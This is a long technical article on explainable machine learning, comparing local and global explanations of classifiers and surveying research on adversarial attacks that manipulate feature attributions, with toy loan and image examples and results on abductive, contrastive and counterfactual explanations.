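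Linear models are different because their local problem has a shortcut. For an approved applicant, one can rank the features by how much changing each one could lower the score, then hold them fixed in that order until changes to the rest could no longer overturn the decision. The global question of whether a feature ever affects a decision has no such shortcut. Suppose a lender adds up whole-number points and approves applicants with at least 13. One feature is worth 1 point, and the others are worth 6, 10 and 14. The 1-point feature matters only if some combination of the others adds up to exactly 12, and none does, so it never affects a decision. With a threshold of 17 it would, because 6 + 10 = 16. With three other features there are only 8 combinations to check, but with 50 there are about a thousand trillion. Searching for such a combination is a version of the subset-sum problem, a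 standard example of a problem that is hard in the worst case.

Global explanations of neural networks may still be impractical, because these results describe worst cases and the "easier" global problem is still coNP-complete. The explanations may also not be very informative. In an image classifier, nearly every pixel could probably change the prediction for some image, so the minimal global set would be nearly the whole picture. For other kinds of explanation, the global problem is not the easier one. To find out whether one feature of one input can change a network's prediction by itself, it is enough to change the feature and run the network again, whereas checking this for all inputs is coNP-complete. And if a set of features only has to preserve the prediction for some share of the possible inputs, calculating that share is in the same complexity class locally and globally for all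 three types of model.

### What attributions reveal about nearby inputs

A refused applicant who wants to know what to change is asking how the model behaves near one input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a feature attribution to answer this question can be no better than guessing. A positive SHAP value for income does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the score, and a value of zero does not guarantee that income makes no difference.

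The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often cite such properties as a reason to trust them.

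A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the reference data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compare three models at x = 0.5:

- f(x) = x, which rises;
- f(x) = 1 − x, which falls;
- f(x) = 0.5, which is flat.

All three models output 0.5 at this input and 0.5 on average, so completeness requires an attribution of 0 in each case. But the applicant should increase x under the first model, decrease it under the second and do nothing under the third.

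The same is true at any input, not only the midpoint. One can leave the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood unchanged and alter the model further away until its average output produces the desired attribution. This requires only that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent.

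Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a statistical test that uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates under the two hypotheses, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, a total of 1. By the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed that total.

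Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that attributions also fail outside this worst case, including for models trained on real data. They first considered a simple family of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is a random number from a bell curve. They calculated that, under mild conditions on the reference data, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each and computing attributions for 20 test examples. They then changed single features by up to 10% of their range and measured how the networks' outputs changed. They tested whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing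 in almost all of the experiments.

Three simpler methods, gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular tasks, where they beat random guessing by a wide margin. On images, every method was close to guessing. In theory, the gradient is perfectly reliable for determining whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in one feature. It can fail for larger changes because it contains no information about how the model behaves further from the input.

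SHAP values still correctly divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which may well be what an applicant who asks "why me and not others?" wants to know. To find out what would happen if the applicant's income were higher, Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend running the model on changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model whose output cannot change too abruptly is sensitive to any of ten features. The test detects sensitivity more than 90% of the time and raises no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method would be impractical for all the pixels of a photograph. For a credit score, it is a direct way to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as the EU court suggested.

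*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. Scores for individual features cannot represent these functions accurately, but scores for groups of features can.

### Studies with users

Experiments suggest that the choice of scope affects what people can do with an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their submodular pick, which selects documents to represent the whole model, by asking crowd workers to choose the better of two text classifiers. Both classifiers sorted online forum posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One relied on words that happened to be common in the training data, and it was right on only 57% of new web pages, compared with 69% for the other. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, who saw LIME explanations for six documents.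 The better classifier was picked by 75% of participants when the documents were chosen at random and by 89% when submodular pick selected them. The explanations were local in both versions, so the improvement came entirely from choosing which ones to show.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked more than 160 crowd workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Two of the four types of explanation were global, describing the model in general, and two were local, dealing with the individual defendant. The local explanations were better at exposing unfair differences between particular cases. The global ones made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to consider it fair. That is not necessarily an advantage, since a model can treat a particular defendant unfairly even if its general rules look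 reasonable.

*Exploring the Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, by Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2022), makes the most direct comparison. In a controlled study, 30 people used a system that recommends research papers and received local explanations, global explanations or both. The combination seemed to help most when participants had to explain how to improve the recommendations. For quickly spotting papers that the system had wrongly recommended or left out, global explanations alone seemed to work better than both together. The results are only suggestive because the study was small and little was at stake. Radensky and colleagues think a higher-stakes or more opaque system might be a better test.

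## Why do studies of adversarial examples concentrate on local explanations?

Studies of adversarial examples that deal with explanations nearly always choose local ones, and few argue for the choice. Vadillo and colleagues, for example, write that they will "focus on local methods" because their paper is about the vulnerability of explainable models to adversarial examples, but they don't explain why that topic calls for local methods. Some possible reasons are matters of principle, which would apply however the field had developed. Others are matters of convenience, such as which methods are popular and which datasets are easy to work with.

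### The unstated argument

The reasoning behind that sentence is probably something like this:

1. An adversarial example is a single input that someone has changed. The model stays the same.
2. A local explanation, g(f, x), depends on that input, so it can change when the input changes.
3. A global explanation, G(f, P), depends on a population of inputs. If P doesn't include the changed input, the explanation stays exactly as it was. If P does include it, only one input among many is different.
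4. Anyone who wants to know what an adversarial example does to an explanation should therefore look at a local one.

This argument from principle is sound but limited. An applicant who fills in a form today cannot change partial dependence curves that the lender calculated last year.

Step 2 means only that a local explanation can change, not that it must. For example, the gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so an adversarial example does not change it even when the prediction becomes wrong. The conclusion also covers only how an attack affects an explanation, not why the model was vulnerable. The reasons for the vulnerability may involve many inputs, for instance when one perturbation works on most of them.

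### Moving one applicant

Local and global explanations can differ greatly, as the toy loan model shows. Its score is x1 + 0.05·sin(40·x2), and the lender approves applicants who score above 0.3. If x2 increases from 0 to π/80 (about 0.039) for the applicant at (0.5, 0), the sine rises from 0 to 1, so the score goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and the lender still approves the loan. The gradient, (1, 2·cos(40·x2)), goes from (1, 2) to (1, 0), which means that the score was twice as sensitive to x2 as to x1 before the change and is not sensitive to x2 at all afterwards. This is an explanation attack, because the explanation changes while the decision stays the same.

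Now suppose this applicant is one of 1,000 the lender uses to calculate global explanations, and that the applicants are spread evenly over both features. The table compares the results before and after the change.

| Explanation | Scope | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for x2 | Local | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x2 | Local | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Integrated gradients for x2, baseline (0, 0) | Local | 0 | 0.05 |
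| Average size of the gradient for x2 | Global | 1.263 | 1.261 |
| Partial dependence on x1 | Global | – | Higher by 0.00005 |
| Partial dependence on x2 | Global | – | No change |

The applicant's own gradient for x2 falls by 2, and the average over 1,000 applicants falls by 2/1,000 = 0.002. Baniecki and Biecek define this kind of global importance as a sum instead of an average. The sum would fall by 2 from about 1,263, which is the same proportional change as in the average. The partial dependence curve for x2 doesn't change, because the calculation overwrites every applicant's x2, including the value that the attacker changed.

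The results of the local methods all change, but not in the same direction. The gradient now shows x2 as irrelevant for this applicant, while the Shapley value shows that it has started to matter, because the ripple now adds 0.05 to the score and previously added nothing. An attacker who wants to hide the role of x2 would succeed against the gradient but fail against the Shapley value.

### How far one input can move an average

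The global averages in this example barely move, and for partial dependence this holds for any model whose output has a limited range. Suppose that the output always lies between −B and B. Each point on a partial dependence curve is an average of n outputs, one for each input in the reference data. Replace one of these inputs, x⁽ᵏ⁾, with any other input z. The other n − 1 outputs stay the same, so at the value v of feature j, the new curve differs from the old one by

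(1/n) × [f(z with xj = v) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ with xj = v)].

Both outputs in the brackets lie between −B and B, so they differ by at most 2B. The curve therefore moves by at most 2B/n at any point.

The limit holds even if z looks nothing like the original input, as when an attacker replaces a photograph of a dog with random noise. In the toy model, scores lie between −0.05 and 1.05, so B is 1.05 and the limit for 1,000 applicants is 0.0021. The movements in the table are far smaller. For a model that outputs a probability between 0 and 1, two outputs can differ by at most 1, which tightens the limit to 1/n.

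A similar limit applies to averages of feature attributions. If every score lies between −A and A and depends only on the model and its own input, changing one input moves the average absolute score by at most A/n. In the toy model, A is 2 for the gradient with respect to x2. But the gradients of a real neural network can be very large, so there may be no useful value of A.

The limit also shows that protection increases gradually with scope. With n = 1, the limit is 2B, the model's whole range, so there is no protection. In a cohort of 20 people, one changed member can move the curve by up to a tenth of B. With a million people in the reference data, a single change would be too small to notice.

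Many local methods also average over reference data, but this doesn't protect them in the same way. To calculate a Shapley value, a program combines the applicant's features with those of many other people. The applicant appears in every combination, so a change to that applicant affects all the terms. This is why the Shapley value in the table moves by 0.05 rather than a thousandth of that.

### When the limit doesn't help

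An attacker who can change m inputs can move a partial dependence curve by up to 2Bm/n. When B is 1 and n is 1,000, the attacker has to change at least 50 inputs to move the curve by 0.1. This would be difficult for one loan applicant, but easy for an employee who prepares the reference data.

The limit also assumes that the model stays the same. If the model changes, all n terms can change together, and a large reference dataset offers no protection. Even a single altered input could cause this if the developers retrained the model on data that included it.

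Finally, some global explanations are not averages. Suppose all 1,000 applicants have x2 = π/80, where the gradient with respect to x2 is 0, and an auditor reports the largest such gradient in the data. If one applicant moves to x2 = 0, the average rises from 0 to only 0.002, but the largest value rises from 0 to 2. An auditor looking for a single case of unfair treatment has the same problem, because one input can change the answer.

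Permutation importance can be the ratio of a model's errors after and before shuffling a feature, as Fisher and colleagues define it, or the difference between them. If the model is very accurate, one adversarial example can have a large effect on the ratio. Suppose a classifier gets 1 of 1,000 test images wrong, and about 100 wrong when a certain feature is shuffled. The ratio is about 100. Replacing one correctly classified image with an adversarial example raises the number of errors before shuffling to 2 and leaves the number afterwards at about 100. This change to 0.1% of the data halves the ratio to about 50, but the difference only falls from about 99 to about 98.

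Step 3 of the argument therefore holds for explanations computed beforehand and for averages over many inputs, but not for every global explanation that includes the changed input.

### What the user sees

A second reason of principle is that people who check individual predictions see local explanations. In Vadillo and colleagues' framework, a person looks at an input and compares the model's predicted class and explanation with those they would have given for the same input. An attacker who wants the person to accept a wrong prediction, or to misunderstand a correct one, has to make the explanation for that input look plausible.

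Pachl, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, give a medical example. Suppose an AI system examines a CT scan for cancer and highlights the region on which it based its diagnosis. An attacker could alter the scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the system highlights a different region, and a radiologist might then take a biopsy from the wrong place. A global explanation of how the system analyzes scans in general would stay the same, but it wouldn't tell the radiologist where to take the biopsy.

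This reason applies only to people who review one case at a time. Vadillo and colleagues mention an analyst who wants to know whether a model is biased against a social group, which is a question about many inputs. They argue that attacks should be designed around the purpose of the explanation, and criticise other researchers for overlooking this. By that standard, an attacker trying to deceive this analyst might well target a global explanation. So the user's point of view doesn't justify leaving out global explanations, even though it is a reason to study local ones in some situations.

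### Access to the model

Changing an input seems to require very little access. Loan applicants fill in their own forms, but normally only insiders can edit the model or the data behind a partial dependence curve. This makes attacks on single inputs more practical, and so a realistic subject for research.

However, Pachl and colleagues found that most published attacks on explanations assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method. Attackers typically need the model's parameters so that they can compute gradients and change an input effectively. An ordinary applicant doesn't know these details, though a developer or a malicious insider might.

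Attacks on global explanations, by contrast, often require the attacker to alter the reference data but not to look inside the model. Baniecki and Biecek list four works that attack global explanations by changing data, and three of them treat the model as a black box, so the attacker only needs to see its outputs. Which attack is easier depends on what the attacker can access. Researchers can download both the models and the data, so access gives them little reason to prefer either kind.

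### Popular methods

The best-known explanation methods are local, and attacks on popular methods matter to more people. Noppel's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), lists Google Scholar citation counts for several of them from February 2026. Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from the activations in a late layer of an image classifier, had 36,871. LIME had 30,255, and the plain gradient had 10,879. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, had 6,468. All four explain single predictions. Noppel considers Grad-CAM an ideal method to test because so many people use it.

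A small survey supports the idea that practice centers on such methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. Feature attribution was by far the most common type, at 70.6%. Respondents more often cited ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%) as reasons for choosing a method than solid research behind it (29.4%). These percentages are rough because the sample was so small.

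Feature attribution is less prominent in recent research. Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 18% were about feature attribution, 31% about concept-based explanations, and 19% about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. The categories overlap, and the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. Noppel calls feature attribution the largest strand of research on explainable AI, which fits the citation counts much better than it fits these newer papers.

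The figures suggest that popularity is a weaker reason for the local focus than it was a few years ago, though they do not directly measure the share of explanations that are local. Concept-based methods such as TCAV describe a whole class of inputs, while an attribution graph, a product of mechanistic interpretability, describes a single prompt. In any case, popularity is a matter of convenience, since it has nothing to do with what an adversarial example is.

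### Image benchmarks

Images suit this research well because trained classifiers are freely available, perturbations have customary size limits, and anyone can see whether a heat map has moved from a dog to the background. Of the nine works in Baniecki and Biecek's list that alter the explanation of a single input, seven used images, and six of those used ImageNet. *eXIAA* (2025) also uses images, and describes a change people can't see that disrupts the explanation without significantly altering the prediction.

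Using images also steers researchers towards local explanations, because global explanations of single pixels are rarely informative, which makes most standard global methods of little use. Four of the five works in the list that attack global explanations used tabular data, on subjects such as bail decisions, heart disease and apartments. The fifth attacked TCAV, which deals with concepts rather than individual pixels.

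There is a good reason to use local explanations for an image classifier, but researchers use image classifiers largely because they are convenient. If the field had developed around loan applications or medical records, researchers might have paid more attention to global explanations.

### How reviews define their scope

Some reviews adopt the local focus in their definitions instead of correcting for these habits. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) cover only post-hoc methods "explaining a single input at a time". They chose these methods because they work with many kinds of models and let researchers improve the model and the explanation method separately.

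These are good reasons to choose post-hoc methods over models that are interpretable by design, but they don't favor local methods over global ones. Global methods such as partial dependence and permutation importance also work with nearly any model, and people can improve them without changing the model.

The restriction then becomes part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker can do and wants to achieve. Noppel and Wressnegger define the attacker as someone who attacks local post-hoc methods. They include attackers who alter an input, as well as more powerful ones who alter the model or even the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. The argument from the single changed input doesn't apply to the more powerful attackers, because changing the model can change both local and global explanations.

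Noppel keeps the same definition and narrows the subject further, to feature attribution. The dissertation's updated tables include 23 entries for attacks that change only the input. This count cannot show how much attention researchers give to global explanations, because the definition excludes them.

### Counting the attacks

Baniecki and Biecek include both local and global explanations, so their list of 25 works is a better guide. Sorting it by what the attacker changes gives the following totals:

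| What the attacker changes | Works | Local explanations only | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single input | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The model, with or without the data | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Only the data behind the explanation | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The explanation itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing (privacy attacks) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 20 | 5 |

One of the four works in the third row attacks both local and global explanations. The two privacy attacks should be counted separately because they leave the explanation unchanged and use it to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Such attacks have their own literature, including reviews such as another *SoK* (2026), which also covers the use of explanations to copy a model. Without the two privacy attacks, 5 of 23 works attack global explanations.

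The count of nine out of nine in the first row mostly follows from the definition of this type of attack. Baniecki and Biecek define it as a change from x to x′ that makes g(f, x′) different from g(f, x) while the prediction stays similar. Only attacks on local explanations can meet that definition, so the count is consistent with the argument of principle but isn't independent support for it.

All nine works in the second row looked only at local explanations, although there is no reason in principle to do so when the attacker changes the model. Habit, reinforced by the popularity of the methods they attacked, seems the most likely reason. Research on defences also concentrates on local explanations. Baniecki and Biecek list 21 works that defend explanations or test how well people cope with manipulated ones, and only two of them include global explanations.

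The survey's search method may exaggerate the imbalance. Baniecki and Biecek began with papers from major conferences and journals, starting with the 2019 work by Ghorbani and colleagues that they regard as the first attack on explanations, and then followed citations to find more. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked local explanations of image classifiers. Later researchers who attacked something else had less reason to cite them, so the search could have missed some of their work.

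Newer reviews don't offer a better count. Pachl and colleagues examined more than 70 works published up to March 2024. They conclude that most attacks are on local methods and cite five works that specifically target global ones, but they don't give totals for the two groups. Their review also includes attacks that use explanations to cause wrong predictions or extract private information, so dividing five by 70 would not give the share of explanation attacks that target global methods.

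## How are adversarial examples and explanations logically related?

Both local and global explanations are logically connected to adversarial examples, so the definitions alone may not explain why the field focuses on local ones. Some local explanations state exactly which changes to an input could alter the prediction, and an adversarial example is a change of that kind. Global explanations have a similar connection, and a classifier with three features is enough to show both.

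### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation answers the question "Why this prediction?" with a minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees the prediction and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why not a different prediction?" It is a minimal set of features that could alter the prediction if they changed while all the others stayed the same.

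Suppose a lender asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the applicant has an income (x1), savings (x2) and a guarantor (x3). The lender approves the loan if

x1 and (x2 or x3)

is true. For an applicant at (1, 1, 1), who has all three, there are two abductive explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. An income and savings are enough without a guarantor, and an income and a guarantor are enough without savings. There are also two contrastive explanations, {1} and {2, 3}. Losing the income would change the decision, and so would losing both the savings and the guarantor.

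Abductive explanations can be much shorter than the steps a model takes to reach a prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which the path to one prediction tests five features, although two of them are enough to guarantee that prediction.

### Each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Marques-Silva traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

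It is easy to check for the applicant at (1, 1, 1):

- The contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. A hitting set needs feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal ones are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.
- The abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 1 is in both, so {1} is a hitting set. Without feature 1, it takes both 2 and 3, which gives {2, 3}.

This works in general because, with some features fixed and the rest free to vary, the prediction can change if and only if every feature in some contrastive explanation is free. Fixing at least one feature in each contrastive explanation therefore keeps the prediction the same.

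Each contrastive explanation is a set of features that an attacker could change to alter the decision. The smallest is {1}, so changing one feature is enough. If the lender checks incomes with employers, the attacker has to change two features. If the lender reliably checks both income and savings, which form an abductive explanation, no attack can work. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) links contrastive explanations to the L0 norm, which counts changed features. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the smallest L0 limit at which an adversarial example exists.

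### Explanations within a distance limit

These definitions let a feature change by any amount, whereas most research on adversarial examples allows only small changes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore add a distance limit, ε:

- An abductive explanation within ε is a minimal set S such that every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and the same values as x on S gets the same prediction as x.
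- A contrastive explanation within ε is a minimal set Y such that some input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε that differs from x only on Y gets a different prediction.

A contrastive explanation within ε exists exactly when an adversarial example within ε does. If there is an adversarial example, changing the features in which it differs from the original input can alter the prediction, so those features either are a contrastive explanation or contain one. Conversely, a contrastive explanation requires, by definition, an input x′ within ε that gets a different prediction, and that input is an adversarial example.

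In this proof, Huang and Marques-Silva use a loose definition of "adversarial example" that requires only that the prediction changes and doesn't mention the true class. The result applies to adversarial examples in the stricter sense if the original prediction was right and ε is small enough that the true class stays the same.

In the toy loan model, which has the score x1 + 0.05·sin(40·x2) and a threshold of 0.3, the explanations depend on the limit. The table shows this dependence for the applicant at (0.5, 0), using the L∞ norm.

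| Limit ε | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | The empty set |
| 0.17 | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
| 0.25 | {x1} | {x1} |

At 0.10, no permitted change can bring the score down to the threshold, so there is no adversarial example and the prediction is safe without holding any feature fixed. At 0.17, lowering x1 alone leaves the score at 0.33, and x2 must change too to take it below 0.3. At 0.25, changing x1 is enough. The hitting-set duality holds in every row.

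A set of features that can alter the prediction within a small limit can still do so within a larger one, but it may no longer be minimal. This is why {x1, x2} disappears from the last row. Such an explanation is therefore incomplete without its limit and norm.

### A similar duality for global explanations

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a second duality, which doesn't depend on any particular input. It relates two kinds of statement about a class:

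- A global explanation of the class is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees this class for every input that has them.
- A counterexample to the class is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other class.

For the lender with three questions, the global explanations of "approve" are {x1 = 1, x2 = 1} and {x1 = 1, x3 = 1}. The counterexamples are {x1 = 0} and {x2 = 0, x3 = 0}.

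Every global explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, some applicant would match both sets, and the lender would have to approve and refuse the same application. For example, {x1 = 1, x2 = 1} contradicts {x1 = 0} on income and {x2 = 0, x3 = 0} on savings. The counterexamples are the minimal consistent sets that contradict every global explanation, and vice versa, so either list can be worked out from the other.

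Counterexamples also lead to adversarial examples. Take the counterexample closest to an input, give the input those values and leave its other features alone. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the counterexample {x1 = 0} gives (0, 1, 1), which changes one feature, while {x2 = 0, x3 = 0} gives (1, 0, 0), which changes two. For another applicant at (1, 1, 0), either counterexample requires only one change. The local explanations for these two applicants are different, but the global list is the same and yields the closest adversarial examples for both. (As before, this assumes that the true class stays the same.)

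A complete global explanation of a class contains the information needed to find an adversarial example for any input in that class, so researchers do not logically need to focus on local explanations.

The obstacle is computation. Ignatiev and colleagues give an algorithm that builds both lists together:

1. Propose a set of feature values that contradicts all the counterexamples found so far.
2. Ask a solver whether these values guarantee the class. If they do, save them as a global explanation.
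3. If they don't, the solver returns an input that has these values but belongs to another class. Remove unnecessary values from it until it is a minimal counterexample, and add this to the list.
4. Repeat until there are no new sets to propose.

Each question to the solver can be very hard to answer, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on neural networks that distinguish the handwritten digits 5 and 6 in images with only black and white pixels. They let just 20 pixels vary in a picture of a 5 and 7 in a picture of a 6. For the 5, each of the 20 pixels was an explanation by itself, so the only counterexample reversed all 20. This matches the theory, but because every other pixel was fixed, the result for the 5 applies only to about a million variants of one picture. That makes it much closer to a local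 explanation than to an account of everything the network would classify as a 5.

Some local properties also make little sense when extended to all inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva criticise a definition of global robustness under which any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same prediction. Suppose a classifier accepts any real numbers as features and predicts at least two classes. Any two inputs it assigns to different classes can be connected by a sequence of inputs, each within ε of the next, and the prediction must change somewhere in that sequence. The classifier therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if the true class changes at the same place.

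### Computing explanations with robustness verifiers

A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within ε of a given input changes the prediction. If the proof fails, the verifier may find an input that does change it. Huang and Marques-Silva use a verifier to compute abductive explanations. Their algorithm frees features one at a time, as in the search for small sufficient sets, and fixes a feature again if the verifier finds an adversarial example after it is freed.

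For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), freeing x1 allows the adversarial example (0, 1, 1), so x1 must stay fixed. Freeing x2 is safe because x3 is still fixed. Freeing x3 as well allows (1, 0, 0), so x3 must also stay fixed. The result is {1, 3}. The algorithm calls the verifier once per feature.

Huang and Marques-Silva tested it on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each had five input features and 300 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Earlier exact methods, which had no distance limit, could handle networks with only about 20 ReLUs.

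An image has many more features, so calling the verifier for one pixel at a time can take too long. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) tests groups of pixels in parallel to find contrastive explanations. The table gives its average results for networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs, with 30 parallel processes.

| Network | Limit ε (L∞) | Time in seconds | Pixels in the explanation |
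|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 17.9 | 130 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.15 | 68.4 | 216 |
| Digits, small fully connected | 0.08 | 91.3 | 66 |
| Digits, fully connected | 0.08 | 588.1 | 186 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 932.8 | 572 |

The method found an explanation in every test. On three of the five networks, a version without parallel processing did not finish any test within four hours.

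More recent methods work on larger models. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reuses information from earlier calls to the verifier and explains a digit classifier with roughly 230,000 ReLUs. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses faster, approximate verification on graphics processors and produced the first explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a common image classifier design, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

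### Cost, size and realism

The main objection to these methods is still their running time. In the worst case, a single call to an exact verifier takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding the smallest explanation is even harder than finding a minimal one.

Freeing many features at once can reduce the computation, but testing each feature separately doesn't show that they can be freed together. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the lender can ignore either savings or the guarantor, but not both. Boumazouza and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much each feature could help another class overtake the predicted one. If the limits for a group add up to too little to change the prediction, it is safe to free the whole group. Because the limits are overestimates, the explanation may include features it doesn't need. Even so, their explanations were consistently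 smaller than those of the leading earlier method and took less time to compute.

Another objection is that the explanations are often too large to be useful. In the table, the explanation for the convolutional digit network includes 572 of the image's 784 pixels. This is partly because verifiers run out of time. If a verifier can't decide whether freeing a feature could change the prediction, the usual algorithm keeps that feature in the explanation. De Palma and colleagues instead separate the features for which the verifier found a change of prediction from those it couldn't decide. For one handwritten digit, the standard explanation covered a large part of the image, while the pixels with a confirmed effect covered only a small part and suggested a recognisable change to the digit.

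Some explanations, however, will stay large even with better verifiers, because an abductive explanation must include a feature from every contrastive explanation. If an attacker could change the prediction by altering any one of 100 non-overlapping groups of pixels, the explanation needs at least 100 pixels. In such cases, the explanation is large because the model is vulnerable.

Critics also object that the definitions count inputs that could never occur. The usual reply is to add a constraint and ignore inputs that violate it. If every applicant must have savings or a guarantor, (1, 0, 0) is impossible, and income alone becomes the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one at (1, 1, 1). This works well when someone can write the constraint down, but nobody has a formula for what counts as a realistic photograph. Izza and Marques-Silva also consider inputs drawn from a probability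 distribution, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. For security, ruling out unrealistic inputs can be a mistake, because an attacker may be able to submit them.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A contrastive explanation lists the features that could change a decision, while a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values. For the toy applicant at (0.5, 0), one contrastive explanation is {x1}, and one counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have refused the loan if x1 had been 0.3.

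The search for a counterfactual, which balances a small change to the input against getting the desired output, can also produce adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as a counterfactual by another name. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees, citing an image classifier that is always right. A picture of a 3 still has a counterfactual, such as a similar-looking picture of a 9, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never makes a mistake.

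| | Counterfactual explanation | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| New prediction | Right or wrong | Must be wrong |
| Distance from the original | As small as possible | Within a chosen limit |
| Typical purpose | To inform someone | To deceive a model |
| Changes people usually look for | Few and realistic | Hard to notice |

Freiesleben treats only the first two rows as differences of definition and considers the first more important. Purposes can overlap, for instance when someone uses a counterfactual to learn how to cheat the system.

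A counterfactual explanation should stay close to the original input because unnecessary changes are misleading. Suppose a woman is denied a loan that she would have got with a higher salary, but the explanation describes a man with a higher salary. She might wrongly conclude that her gender counted against her. An attacker doesn't have this concern and may prefer a larger change, since adversarial examples further from the decision boundary are more likely to work on other models too.

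In a loan application, a counterfactual might be a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example might be a false claim to have two more pets, which doesn't affect the applicant's ability to repay but helps if the model gives higher scores to applicants with more pets.

For images, the same search usually produces adversarial examples. Freiesleben argues that this is because training images from different classes are far apart, so the nearest image with a different prediction is probably unlike any training image. The model's predictions are unreliable on such images, so the new prediction is likely to be wrong. When the inputs are a few meaningful features, models tend to be more reliable away from their training data, and people searching for counterfactuals often add constraints to keep the results realistic.

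## How can a small change to an input overturn its explanation?

A gradient is the slope of the model's score at one input, and it can change abruptly even where the score barely moves. In the toy loan model, moving x2 by about 0.039 raised the applicant's score by only 0.05 but changed the gradient from (1, 2) to (1, 0). How fast the gradient changes depends on the curvature of the score, which can be large even when the gradient is small.

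### Curvature

Differentiating the toy score twice with respect to x2 gives

∂²f/∂x2² = −80·sin(40·x2).

This second derivative is the rate at which the slope for x2 changes, and its size reaches 80 at x2 = π/80. Moving x2 by 0.01 from there changes the slope by about 0.8 but the score by only about 0.004.

The second derivative is large because of the ripple's frequency. A ripple of height a and frequency k adds at most a to the score, a·k to the slope and a·k² to the second derivative. For the loan model, these limits are 0.05, 2 and 80. If the ripple had a tenth of the height and ten times the frequency, the slope would still reach 2, but the second derivative would reach 800. The applicant could then take the slope from 2 to 0 by moving x2 only 0.0039, which would raise the score by 0.005. The ripple's height can be reduced and its frequency increased indefinitely, so even a tiny change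 in the score doesn't guarantee a similar explanation.

An attacker can also hold the score constant by using one feature to cancel the effect of the other. If the applicant moves from (0.5, 0) to (0.45, π/80), the lower x1 subtracts 0.05 from the score and the ripple adds 0.05. The score is 0.5 at both points, but the gradient still changes from (1, 2) to (1, 0).

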